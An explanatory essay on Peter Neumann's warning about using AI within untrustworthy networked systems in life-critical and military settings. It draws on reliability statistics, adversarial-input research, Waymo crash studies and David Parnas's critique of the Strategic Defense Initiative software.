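# Using AI and networked systems that are not trustworthy enough in life-critical and national-security settings

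## Neumann's warning and the terms it uses

A life-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, and many such systems now include artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a hospital scanner makes images of a patient's chest, and software writes them to files. The hospital network carries the files to a server, where an AI program marks spots that look like tumours. A clinician opens the marked images at a workstation and decides whether to order a biopsy. If she accepts the program's result, she is relying on the scanner, the file-writing software, the network, the server and the workstation as well as the AI program.

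She relies on the AI component, which is the trained model and the code that runs it. She also relies on the scanner's detectors, the operating system of the machine that stores the images, the network, the electricity supply, her screen, and the colleague who typed in the patient's name. Even if the model works perfectly, an error in any of these can give it a wrong picture or another patient's picture. The total system is everything whose behaviour determines the outcome, including the AI component, the other equipment, people and procedures.

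Peter G. Neumann, an American computer scientist, spent much of his seventy-year career arguing that engineers should judge computers as whole systems. In the 1960s he worked at Bell Laboratories on Multics, an early attempt to let many users share one computer securely. He joined SRI International, a research institute in California, in 1971. He was still working full time when he died in May 2026, aged 93, according to *Peter G. Neumann, who warned of computer security risks, dies at 93* (2026), The Star's reprint of his New York Times obituary.

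He was best known for the RISKS Forum, an online digest of computer failures reported by readers, which he moderated and commented on for some forty years. Neumann (2024), in *Annual Report Relating to the ACM Risks Forum*, dates its start to 1 August 1985, when the president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, asked him to run it. The digest covered military systems from the beginning. As he recalled in *Reflections on Computer-Related Risks*, a 2008 column in Communications of the ACM, the first issue carried items on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American antimissile programme, and on the resignation of the software engineer David Parnas from a group that advised on it. Because readers report failures and not systems that worked, the archive can show that a kind of failure happens but is a poor guide to how often.

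### The column of June 2023

Neumann also ran a series of columns called Inside Risks. His June 2023 column, "Computer-Related Risks and Remediation Challenges", appeared in Communications of the ACM. In it, he sorts the misuses of computing into five kinds, but warns that the list is only illustrative and that some cases belong to more than one kind.

People apply technology to problems that are not fundamentally technological. Neumann's example is cryptocurrency as a remedy for distrust of banks. Criminals use technology for crimes that once needed no computer, for example by sending fraudulent e-mails that deliver ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Institutions use it for legitimate purposes on bad foundations, such as an election without a worthwhile audit trail. Companies use it to support a questionable business model. Neumann cites advertising that relies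 on private data, and Southwest Airlines, which put off replacing its archaic software until its whole operation broke down. The remaining kind, fourth in his list, is the use of technology that is not trustworthy enough for the application. He thinks this kind is especially relevant to national security and life-critical uses.

Neumann uses "misuse" in an unusual sense, which can include well-intentioned uses that demand more than the technology can deliver. A hospital that buys a tumour detector may be misusing the technology in this sense, even though it means well and its patients may benefit.

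Neumann gives AI one sentence under that heading. He writes that some people see AI as a panacea "even when embedded in untrustworthy systems and networks", and that a compromise of those systems might reduce the AI's integrity, its predictability and the safety of the total system. This claim covers only damage that spreads from the surrounding systems into the AI, to which even a flawless model would be exposed. Neumann says only that this might happen. He gives no example of it happening to an AI and no estimate of how often it does, and he names nobody who sees AI as a panacea. The sentence is an expert's description of a mechanism in an opinion column, and proof that the mechanism operates would have to come from other sources.

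In the same column, Neumann makes the broader and stronger claim that today's technology is not trustworthy enough for many critical applications "even if it were ...". If he is right, better staff training will not make it trustworthy enough. He asks instead for more research on assurance (the evidence and reasoning that justify confidence in a stated property), better hardware and software engineering, and more oversight. He adds that much of the problem lies outside technology.

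### Properties that belong only to the whole

Neumann gave the reasoning behind the warning a year earlier, in his June 2022 Communications of the ACM column, *Toward Total-System Trustworthiness*. He argues that designers should write down the properties they want from the total system as requirements. He calls these properties emergent because they appear only in the whole system, and engineers often cannot derive them from the properties of the components.

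Deadlock is a simple example. One program holds the printer and waits for the disk, while another holds the disk and waits for the printer. Each may be correct on its own, but together they wait forever, so freedom from deadlock is a property of the pair. Neumann mentions THE, Edsger Dijkstra's operating system from the 1960s, which came with a conceptual proof that its layers could never deadlock with one another. Years later, somebody found a deadlock inside a single layer, a case the proof had not covered.

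According to Neumann, system failures tend to arise in the interactions between components, though how often depends on how independent the designers kept those components. In *Position Paper*, a survey of health-care items from RISKS, Neumann (2024) recalls the best-known case, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had a physical interlock that kept a change of operating mode from doing damage. Neumann says the Therac-25's programmer forgot about that interlock, and the machine killed or maimed some of its patients. An inspector who looked only at the software or only at the hardware could have missed the danger, because it lay in how the two depended on each other.

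Neumann concludes that total-system trustworthiness is a very long-term goal that nobody can ever completely achieve "with any realistic sense of assurance". He calls this almost self-evident and does not try to prove it, but he gives reasons elsewhere in the column. Requirements are incomplete, specifications leave things out, tools are inadequate, people program sloppily, and attackers look for the flaws that remain. Even when engineers have proved things about a chip's design, someone still has to show that the manufactured chip does what the design specifies and nothing else. Neumann still wants the effort to continue, at least for new systems. He is much less hopeful about old ones, which are most of what hospitals and utilities own. Meanwhile, he recommends independent sanity checks on whether a system's results are correct, or at least within realistic bounds.

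The 2022 column also has a paragraph on AI, but its complaint, unlike the one from 2023, is about the AI component itself. Neumann writes that the component's trustworthiness is hard to prove or even evaluate for all circumstances, that its developers may have trained it badly for the intended use, and that the training data may contain deliberate or accidental bias. AI in life-critical systems "would seem very risky" to him, especially where the result must be demonstrably sound, though he grants that it is finding many useful applications. The 2022 column anticipates the 2023 complaint in its discussion of cryptography. Neumann writes that people sometimes see cryptography as a panacea too, and that over-reliance on it worries him most when it runs on hardware or operating systems that an attacker can compromise. The famous part of the warning is therefore an old argument about computers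 in general, applied to AI. If anything, that counts in its favour, since the argument does not depend on how good the models become.

Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, listed as an open research problem in *Trustworthy AI* (2020) whether proofs about an AI component can be combined into a proof about the system around it. She asks how verifying a component "lifts" to the system, and which properties of a system cannot be established from its parts.

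### Trust, faults and compromise

Several words in Neumann's sentence have everyday meanings that overlap. Trust is the reliance people place on something, whether or not it deserves it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines trust in one of its publications as a belief that an entity meets certain expectations and can be relied on. Trustworthiness is the degree to which something deserves that reliance, for a stated purpose and under stated conditions. Trust and trustworthiness can easily differ. For example, one RISKS item concerns "painless" glucose monitors, which are popular, and so widely trusted, although there is little evidence that they help most people with diabetes.

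NIST describes trustworthiness as being worthy of trust to fulfil "whatever critical requirements may be needed", wording it adapted from Neumann's 2004 work. Another NIST entry, *trustworthiness (system)*, covers only how far a system can be expected to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information it handles, along with people's privacy, across the full range of threats. That may be enough for a records database, but it doesn't cover whether an infusion pump delivers the right dose.

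A fault is an accidental defect. For example, a problem with a connected mobile app, not an attack, drained the batteries of an insulin pump. The pumps shut down unexpectedly, and more than 200 people with diabetes were injured. A compromise is the state in which an attacker has taken away a property that other parts of the system rely on. A weakness alone is not a compromise. In 2022 security researchers reported seven vulnerabilities in remote-management software that ran in more than 150 kinds of connected device, including medical devices, from over 100 companies. Three of them would have let an intruder take full control of a device. Until an intruder does so, the device is only vulnerable, but its owner has no good way to tell from the outside whether it has been compromised.

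### What attackers and accidents take away

Security means protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against attackers. Availability means that people can use the system when they need it. Ransomware usually attacks availability. In one case from Neumann's survey, it forced three hospitals to turn away all but the most critical patients.

Integrity means that nobody has altered data, software or hardware without authority and that no fault has corrupted them. A defence against one of these threats may be useless against the other. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain this with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob. To guard against noise on the line, Alice also sends a checksum, a short number CRC(*m*) computed from the message. Bob computes the same number from the message he receives, and if the two differ, he knows that something has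 been corrupted. This does not stop an adversary from rewriting the message, because anyone can compute a new checksum to match. Alice therefore uses a message authentication code instead, MAC(*m*, *k*), which also depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Without the key, the adversary cannot produce a code that matches the altered message. A hospital whose image files carry only checksums can detect accidental corruption but has no protection against an intruder who alters an image and replaces its checksum. Even small alterations can change a classifier's output from "benign" to "malignant", as in an experiment on skin lesions that Wing cites.

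Confidentiality is the property that information reaches only those with authority to have it. Millions of X-rays of American patients were not confidential for more than three years, because hospitals and clinics kept them on insecure image servers that anyone could reach over the Internet. Privacy, by contrast, is a person's claim to control information about himself or herself. Neumann's survey includes research that found that 96% of US hospital websites passed information about their visitors to Meta, Google, data brokers and other third parties. The hospitals had put the tracking tools on their own pages, so no one had to break in to get the data. The visitors presumably expected a hospital to be discreet, but they had no say in where their information went.

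Survivability is the ability to keep delivering essential services during an attack, a fault or an outage, and to recover afterwards. Neumann notes that hospitals have learned to keep standby generators, which let them keep working through a power outage. The generators do not protect them from other kinds of failure. During a heatwave in Britain, for example, one hospital's computers failed and left its doctors without patient records.

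Predictability is the degree to which people can foresee a system's behaviour in use from its specification, from analysis and from tests. Graffiti on a stop sign, in another experiment that Wing cites, made a classifier report that it was not a stop sign, and a tester who had shown it only clean signs would have had no inkling of this. She explains why trained models are harder to foresee than ordinary programs. In conventional verification an engineer tries to prove

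*E*, *M* ⊨ *P*

which reads: in the environment *E*, the program *M* satisfies the property *P*. The proof covers every input at once, or else the attempt turns up a counterexample. For a trained model Wing proposes

*D*, *M* ⊨ *P*

where *D* describes the data, including data that the model has never met. Nobody wants a proof for all conceivable data, since the model only has to work on the sort the world produces, and so somebody must specify what that sort is. But the assumptions that go into *D* may well be the ones that went into building *M*. If they are wrong, the model and the proof about it fail together. Wing sees ways round this, such as checking *D* separately with statistical methods, or starting from a description small enough for people to inspect by hand and refining it. She offers them as lines of research.

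### Safe but insecure, secure but unsafe

Safety is the word most often confused with security, and some languages have only one word for both. Lin and his colleagues separate the two by intent, defining AI safety as not causing unintended harm and AI security as resilience against deliberate attack.

They give examples of a system that is safe but insecure and one that is secure but unsafe. A self-driving car may be safe in normal conditions, keeping its lane and stopping for pedestrians, but insecure because a stranger could take it over by remote control. A medical AI may be well defended against data theft but unsafe because a bias it picked up in training can harm patients, even without an attack. Both examples are illustrations rather than reports of particular products, but the second resembles a real problem outside AI. One RISKS item describes devices used in treating Covid-19 that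 can give errors for patients with dark skin.

It is simpler to define safety by whether the system harms people, and security by one family of causes, deliberate attacks, than to separate the two by intent. If safety covered only unintended harm, it would exclude a crash caused by a hijacker. Lin and colleagues call such a crash a safety failure, which seems right. Neumann's warning also depends on defining safety by outcome, because he fears that an attack on a network could make the total system less safe. Others use "safety" much more broadly; the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, as Lin and colleagues point out, counts malicious use of AI as a safety problem.

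On the outcome reading, the car in the example is safe only if nobody attacks it, and track tests can show that it is safe under that condition. Once the car has a radio link to the outside world, the condition can no longer be assumed, even though the driving software is unchanged. Safety flaws can also weaken security, because an attacker can exploit a flaw such as a predictable bias, and repairing it may create a new vulnerability. Improving security can sometimes make a system less safe. Training a model hard against tampered inputs may make it less accurate on ordinary ones, so a hospital that trained its tumour detector this way could miss more tumours in scans that nobody had tampered with.

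## When is a technology trustworthy enough for its use?

Suppose a hospital's tumour detector misses five of every hundred tumours. The hospital could use it to sort the day's scans so that a radiologist reads the suspicious ones first. She still reads all of them, and a patient whose tumour the program missed waits her usual turn. The hospital could also use the same program to decide which scans nobody needs to read. Then five of every hundred patients with a tumour would go home with a false all-clear. Most people would call the program trustworthy enough for sorting scans but not nearly trustworthy enough for dismissing them, although its error rate is the same in both uses.

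Whether a technology is "trustworthy enough" therefore depends on four things: the property claimed for it, the conditions of use, the harm if it fails, and the assurance available. In the example, the claimed property (the program finds 95 tumours in 100) stays the same, but the harm from a failure grows, so a prudent hospital should demand more assurance. If the conditions change, because the hospital buys a new scanner or the radiologist begins to skim whatever the program leaves unmarked, the old figure may no longer reflect what happens to patients.

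The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software on its own, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. The agency judges a program only by its role in a specific function of a specific aircraft. The hazards lie in the program's surroundings, so nobody can say whether it is safe without knowing where it will run.

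The more severe the harm a failure could cause, the rarer failures must be. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate in that setting. The tolerable level for an airliner may differ from the level for the same aircraft in military service. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) explains that armed forces often accept less protection against a system's own faults because protection from the enemy calls for sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative designs that protect against faults.

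The best-known target comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the combined working life of all aircraft of a type. Those aircraft make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is roughly one failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini show that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

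### Counting hours without a failure

The obvious way to check such a target is to run the system and wait. Suppose that it fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is

*P*(no failure in *t* hours) = e^(−λ*t*)

If λ were 3/*t*, this probability would be e^(−3), or just under 5%. A tester who has seen no failures in *t* hours can therefore reject any rate above about 3/*t* at 95% confidence, because a system with a higher rate would run that long without failing less than 5% of the time. The tester can also use the formula to calculate how long a system must run without failing to show that it meets a given target.

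| Target: no more than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | One unit, running continuously | 10,000 units, running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 4 months |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

Testing works well at the top of the table but becomes impractical at the bottom. Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, reached the same conclusion by a slightly different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated the expected wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The wait is 1.14 million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once, and such equipment usually costs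 too much to test more than ten.

Littlewood and Strigini start from what an observer should believe. Someone with no prior opinion who has watched *t*₀ hours of failure-free running should put the chance of a further *t* hours without failure at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. A 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion hours of testing without failure, which is a third of the testing needed to meet the 95% standard but just as impractical. An observer can claim more confidence only by holding strong beliefs about the system's reliability before the test, and those beliefs need their own justification.

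Faster computers make it slightly easier to establish extreme reliability by testing. Butler and Finelli found that quick tests could do this for a system that takes only one input a day or a month, but a flight-control computer takes ten or more a second, which leaves no idle time for a tester to skip. By 2011, when Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, engineers could run very large numbers of simulated tests cheaply. The main doubts by then were whether the simulator resembled reality and whether the program that marked each answer right or wrong was itself correct. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who believed they had set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

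All these calculations rest on three assumptions. The first is that failures are independent, so that 10,000 units running for an hour provide 10,000 separate hours of evidence. Ten thousand cars that drive through the same dry summer provide no evidence about rain. The second is that the software stays the same. An update makes a new program, and a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, so a strict tester would restart the count of test hours after every change. The third is that the tests resemble use, with each kind of situation occurring about as often as it will in service.

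Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure by the fortieth failure, and for 70 times by the 130th. Each gain in reliability required more running time than the last. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of operation.

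Letting several programs vote does not help much either. Butler and Finelli consider a system that runs three versions of a program once a second, each written by a separate team and each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any run. The chance that two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but it could be as high as one in a hundred if they do not. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs each. Joint failures were far more common than they would have been with independent failures, because some inputs are hard to handle and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

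A long test can easily miss a link between the failures of different versions. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would overestimate the whole system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

### The attacker chooses the input

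The chance that a program fails on an input can be written as

*p* = Σ *Q*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is a possible input, *Q*(*x*) is how often it occurs in ordinary use, and *f*(*x*) is 1 if the program fails on it and 0 otherwise. A tester who samples from ordinary use estimates *p*, which is how often the program fails in that use, but does not learn how many inputs make it fail.

An attacker replaces *Q* with his own choice of inputs. If he finds one input on which the program fails and can deliver it, *p* becomes 1. A failure that would have turned up once in a billion hours of testing then happens whenever he likes. He also breaks the other assumptions. Failures are no longer independent, because he can send the same input to every unit at the same time, and he can wait until an update opens a hole. This is the normal case for a weapon or an air-defence radar, since the enemy decides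 what it will meet in war and peacetime trials can sample only what the testers thought of.

Trained models are particularly exposed to deliberate attack. One classifier called a benign skin lesion malignant after a small alteration to its input. Such alterations would almost never arise by chance, so tests on ordinary inputs would not reveal the weakness. Researchers have made progress against simple attacks of this kind, but the National Academies committee found that attackers keep developing more sophisticated ones and that defence remains difficult.

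The attacker still has to find the input and get it to the machine, and this may be hard. But the difficulty depends on the attacker's skill and access, which failure-free hours don't measure.

### What engineers do besides testing

Airliners fly with computers that have not had 342,000 years of testing. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), critical-systems specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that this can be reasonable because engineers first build confidence that a design contains few or no faults, then support that confidence with a feasible amount of testing.

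Confidence that a system has no faults comes from understanding its design. Engineers identify the hazards and write requirements that remove or reduce them. They then check that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything in the program that the requirements did not call for is harmless. If this work leaves them 95% confident that the system has no faults, then on Bloomfield and Rushby's account, *n* hours without failure support a prediction of about another 10*n* hours without failure. An observer with no prior opinion could give only even odds of another *n* hours.

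A manufacturer can also build up the claim in stages. Only a few aircraft are in service in the first year, so confidence in 100,000 hours of operation may be enough, and 10,000 hours of testing is sufficient for that. Experience from the first year then supports the claim for the second, when more aircraft are in service, and so on. The car-safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to this method when it relies only on tests and accumulating mileage. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it needs well-founded confidence at the start, and they concede that early users bear more risk than later ones.

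It is hard to have this starting confidence in AI. Developers train a model by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until it performs well on a finite set of examples. They have no specification that defines, say, a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so they have nothing precise to check the program against. Nobody knows what most of the numbers do, so nobody can show that the unneeded parts are harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible at present to understand AI well enough for this confidence, and they call proposals for AI with mathematical guarantees speculative. They would instead surround the AI with simpler components that check it.

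The National Academies committee reached a similar view and gave five reasons:

- A model's outputs are statistical estimates, and perfect results on the training data would not guarantee perfect results afterwards.
- Nobody can trust a model on inputs that its training data did not cover, and with images or radar returns it is hard even to define what the data covered.
- Existing methods are poor at recognising that an input is new.
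- Engineers cannot inspect a large network for gaps, because they do not understand its internals.
- Small deliberate changes to an input can cause large mistakes.

The committee compares an error rate of 5%, which it calls excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems must reach. It judges that gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison is rough, because the first rate is per photograph and the second is per hour, and a car that misreads one video frame gets another a fraction of a second later. But successive frames of the same lorry look much alike, so a car that misreads one tends to misread the next, and the committee's conclusion probably still holds.

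The committee's main finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and seldom talk to each other. The committee also says that companies have already deployed systems in public without first ensuring that they had the safety properties needed to protect people.

A sceptic could reply that classical assurance has never proved its case either. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that the aviation software guidelines of their day required a very low failure probability, acknowledged that nobody could demonstrate it, and allowed certification by an insufficient method instead. They calculated that, for somebody with no prior opinion, a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n* has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding again, so after ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure on the next attempt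 is still one in twelve.

Classical methods have a track record. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident to a modern airliner has been caused by a program that failed to meet its specification. The accidents involving software came from bad requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. This evidence became available only after the aircraft had flown, and it does not prove that the next design is sound. AI developers cannot rely on this record because they do not build their models the same way.

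### The human driver as the standard

The standard so far has been an absolute number. A serious objection is that a hospital or a city chooses between AI and whatever it uses now. If people or older machines kill more often than the AI would, demanding no more than one failure in a billion hours will cause more deaths. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this point for robotic surgery in 1993. They argued that because human surgeons are quite prone to failure, a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, in part by allowing operations that no human could perform.

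Human drivers set a low standard for safety. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, about 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and fatal accidents happen a little more than ten times per billion miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is about three fatal accidents in every ten million hours, or 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner. New flight control technology has a very high standard to meet because the existing system is so safe. On the National Academies' figures for 2022, a person could take a jet flight every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

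By the 3/*t* rule, a company's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show at 95% confidence that they meet even the low standard of doing no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are ten times better would take ten times as many miles. Researchers therefore count less serious crashes, which happen often enough to compare.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi business, has the most public evidence. Its own peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It compared rates for eleven types of crash with human benchmarks built from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious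 injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), followed in July 2026. The researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Their main difficulty was that driverless-car companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22% for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police.

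Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance in the same places and years, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) shows that the results varied by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

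By chance, the count of 64 could plausibly have been anywhere between about 49 and 82, and even 82 would be a reduction of nearly 60%. Judging what a reasonable person would report adds some uncertainty, but if anything it makes Waymo look worse, since real drivers often fail to report what a reasonable person would. Comparing Waymo with the average human driver may also overstate its advantage, because the average driver has an older car. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), therefore also compared Waymo with people driving recent models that have modern driver-assistance systems, and found that Waymo's injury claims were still 90% lower.

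Waymo's more recent claims are larger, but they come from the company itself. EVwire reports Waymo's figure of 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries over 220 million miles through March 2026, or about three such crashes compared with the 48 expected from the human benchmark.

The objection is right about ordinary driving in these cities. Refusing these cars because nobody can prove a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours would lead to more injuries. The result applies only to Waymo and to the versions of its software that drove those miles. No other company publishes the mileage needed for the same calculation. The property measured is also narrow. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) criticizes the IIHS count for leaving out cars that pass stopped school buses or block emergency vehicles, and blocking an ambulance can lead to a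 death without any collision.

The public may expect a technology to be safer than humans doing the same task. Human drivers in Germany cause about 3,200 deaths a year. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough, because 320 deaths a year from driverless cars would be a disaster. They suggest a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Diess was predicting how people would react, which does not show that they would be right to prefer 3,200 deaths caused by human drivers to 320 caused by driverless cars.

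### One program in every car

Human drivers make their mistakes separately, so one falling asleep in Phoenix doesn't make another in Austin more likely to look at a phone. But the cars in a driverless fleet run the same software and receive updates from the same company, so one fault or attack could affect them all at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Bloomfield and Rushby identify the way updates are distributed as a source of this risk, and cite CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in July 2024.

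A crash rate per mile provides almost no evidence about the danger of events that strike the whole fleet. A thousand cars that drive for a year provide a thousand car-years of evidence about ordinary crashes, but only one year of evidence about fleet-wide accidents. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Even if six years had passed without a fleet-wide accident, the 3/*t* rule would exclude only fleet-wide accidents that happen more often than once every two years, no matter how many cars were in the fleet or how many miles they drove.

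A rough calculation shows how large a risk could go undetected. Suppose that 10,000 driverless cars each drive 50,000 miles a year. They would have about 2,000 crashes a year at the human rate in the IIHS study and 640 at Waymo's rate, or 1,360 fewer. Suppose also that a single fault or attack could make every car crash once. If that happened more than about once every seven years, it would cause more crashes than the lower rate prevented. Ruling out such a frequency at 95% confidence would take 22 years without a single such event.

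The example is deliberately extreme. Many of the cars would be parked, and others might stop, as Waymo cars did during a power cut in San Francisco. If the event made only one car in ten crash, it would have to happen more than once a year to cancel the benefit, and six years without one would be enough to rule out that rate. The answer therefore depends mostly on how many cars one fault can affect and what those cars then do. Engineers have to learn this from the design of the cars and the network, because the crash statistics contain almost no information about it.

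Systems with long records of reliability have failed suddenly before. Littlewood and Strigini write that telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly met their target of no more than three minutes out of service a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. For attacks, even the estimate based on years without failure is too optimistic, because it assumes a constant rate. The chance of an attack can jump when somebody discovers a flaw, and the earlier record covers only the years when nobody knew how to exploit it.

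## What it means to treat AI as a cure-all

To treat AI as a cure-all is to infer that a whole system will do better because one of its components is capable, without examining the rest. For example, a hospital manager might read that a new AI program finds 99% of the tumours in a set of test images, while the program her hospital uses finds 90%. She buys the new one and expects the hospital to miss fewer tumours. She may well be right, but the test isn't enough to show it, because it measured the program alone, and a patient's diagnosis also depends on the scanner, the network, the records and the clinician.

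A hypothetical example shows how the inference can fail. Suppose a patient with a tumour gets the right diagnosis only if the program receives the correct, undamaged scan, the program finds the tumour, and the clinician then acts correctly. If these steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of a right diagnosis is the product of each step's chance of success.

| | Correct scan arrives | Program finds the tumour | Clinician acts correctly | Right diagnosis |
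|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 98% | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| New program | 98% | 99% | 90% | 87% |
| Perfect program | 98% | 100% | 90% | 88% |
| New program, less careful clinician | 98% | 99% | 80% | 78% |

The new program is a real improvement, but a perfect one would add only one more percentage point because the other two steps now limit the result. In the last row, the clinician relies on the program and checks less than she used to, so patients do slightly worse than with the old program. The manager assumed that the other steps were good enough and would stay as they were.

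Adopting AI is justified when somebody has measured the gain in actual use. The Waymo studies did this for driving by counting crashes, whether the fault lay in the driving software, a sensor or the brakes. A hospital could do it by comparing how many tumours it misses with and without the program, on its own patients and equipment. It would then not need to understand how the parts work together, at least for failures common enough to count. Buyers treat AI as a cure-all when they adopt it without such figures, for example after seeing only its results on test images, whether they are enthusiastic or cautious.

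Hardly anyone would say openly that AI cures everything, so this reasoning is easier to recognise by what a designer or buyer did not examine.

### The missile shield

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), sensors and weapons in orbit and on the ground would detect and track Soviet missiles, tell their warheads from decoys and shoot them down. Software would coordinate all this, a job the planners called battle management.

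David Parnas joined the panel that advised on the computing and resigned on 28 June 1985. He did not oppose defence work, and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He sent eight short essays with his resignation. Communications of the ACM reprinted them that December as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), in connection with Neumann's RISKS Forum.

Most of Parnas's reasons concerned the system as a whole. The programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the battle. Nobody could predict which parts of the computer network would survive an attack, or test the system under realistic conditions before it was needed. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field (Parnas mentioned the debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam),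 but this battle would be too short for repairs. The sensors and weapons would also have their own large programs, which separate teams would keep changing.

Parnas concluded that nobody could ever believe "with any confidence" that the shield would work, though he did not claim to have proved that it would fail. A country that gave up its other defences because of the shield would be relying on it without adequate evidence that it worked.

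In one essay, Parnas considered whether AI could help with missile defence, and he distinguished two meanings of the term. Some people meant any program that solves a problem that used to require human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, but each solution was specific to its problem, and he could find no common technique to apply to missile defence. Others meant a particular method, in which programmers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and turn the rules into a program. He thought this method dangerous because the rules turned out to be inconsistent and incomplete, and programmers added a new one whenever the old ones failed, until nobody understood the program well enough to predict when it would fail next. There might also be no experts to ask, since Parnas doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

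In 1985, developers mostly built AI from such rules, while today they train models on examples. A trained model doesn't need an expert who can explain his rules, but it needs examples of decoys, which an enemy keeps secret. Parnas's complaint about trial and error applies to trained models at least as well. But the arguments in the other essays would hold even if he had been wrong about AI. A program that recognised every decoy would still have sent its results through a network under attack, to weapons whose software nobody had tested in battle.

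His critics had serious answers. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported that some thought he had given up too soon on a project whose problems the panel was there to solve. Charles Seitz, another member, told the paper that there were other opinions. In a letter drafted a month after the resignation, John McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of AI research, pointed to AT&T's telephone software, which had 50 million lines of code against an estimated 6 to 10 million instructions for SDI, and which had worked from the moment the company switched it on. He also thought that engineers could prove parts of the missile program correct and test the rest in simulated battles harder than a real one, but he did not suggest that AI would make the difference.

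The telephone comparison rebuts the claim that nobody can write so large a program. It gives much less reason to trust the program in battle, because callers do not try to defeat the exchange, and engineers can watch ordinary traffic and fix what goes wrong. A telephone company can also survive an outage, as AT&T did in January 1990. Simulation gives better grounds for confidence, but a simulated attack contains only the decoys and tricks that the defenders have imagined.

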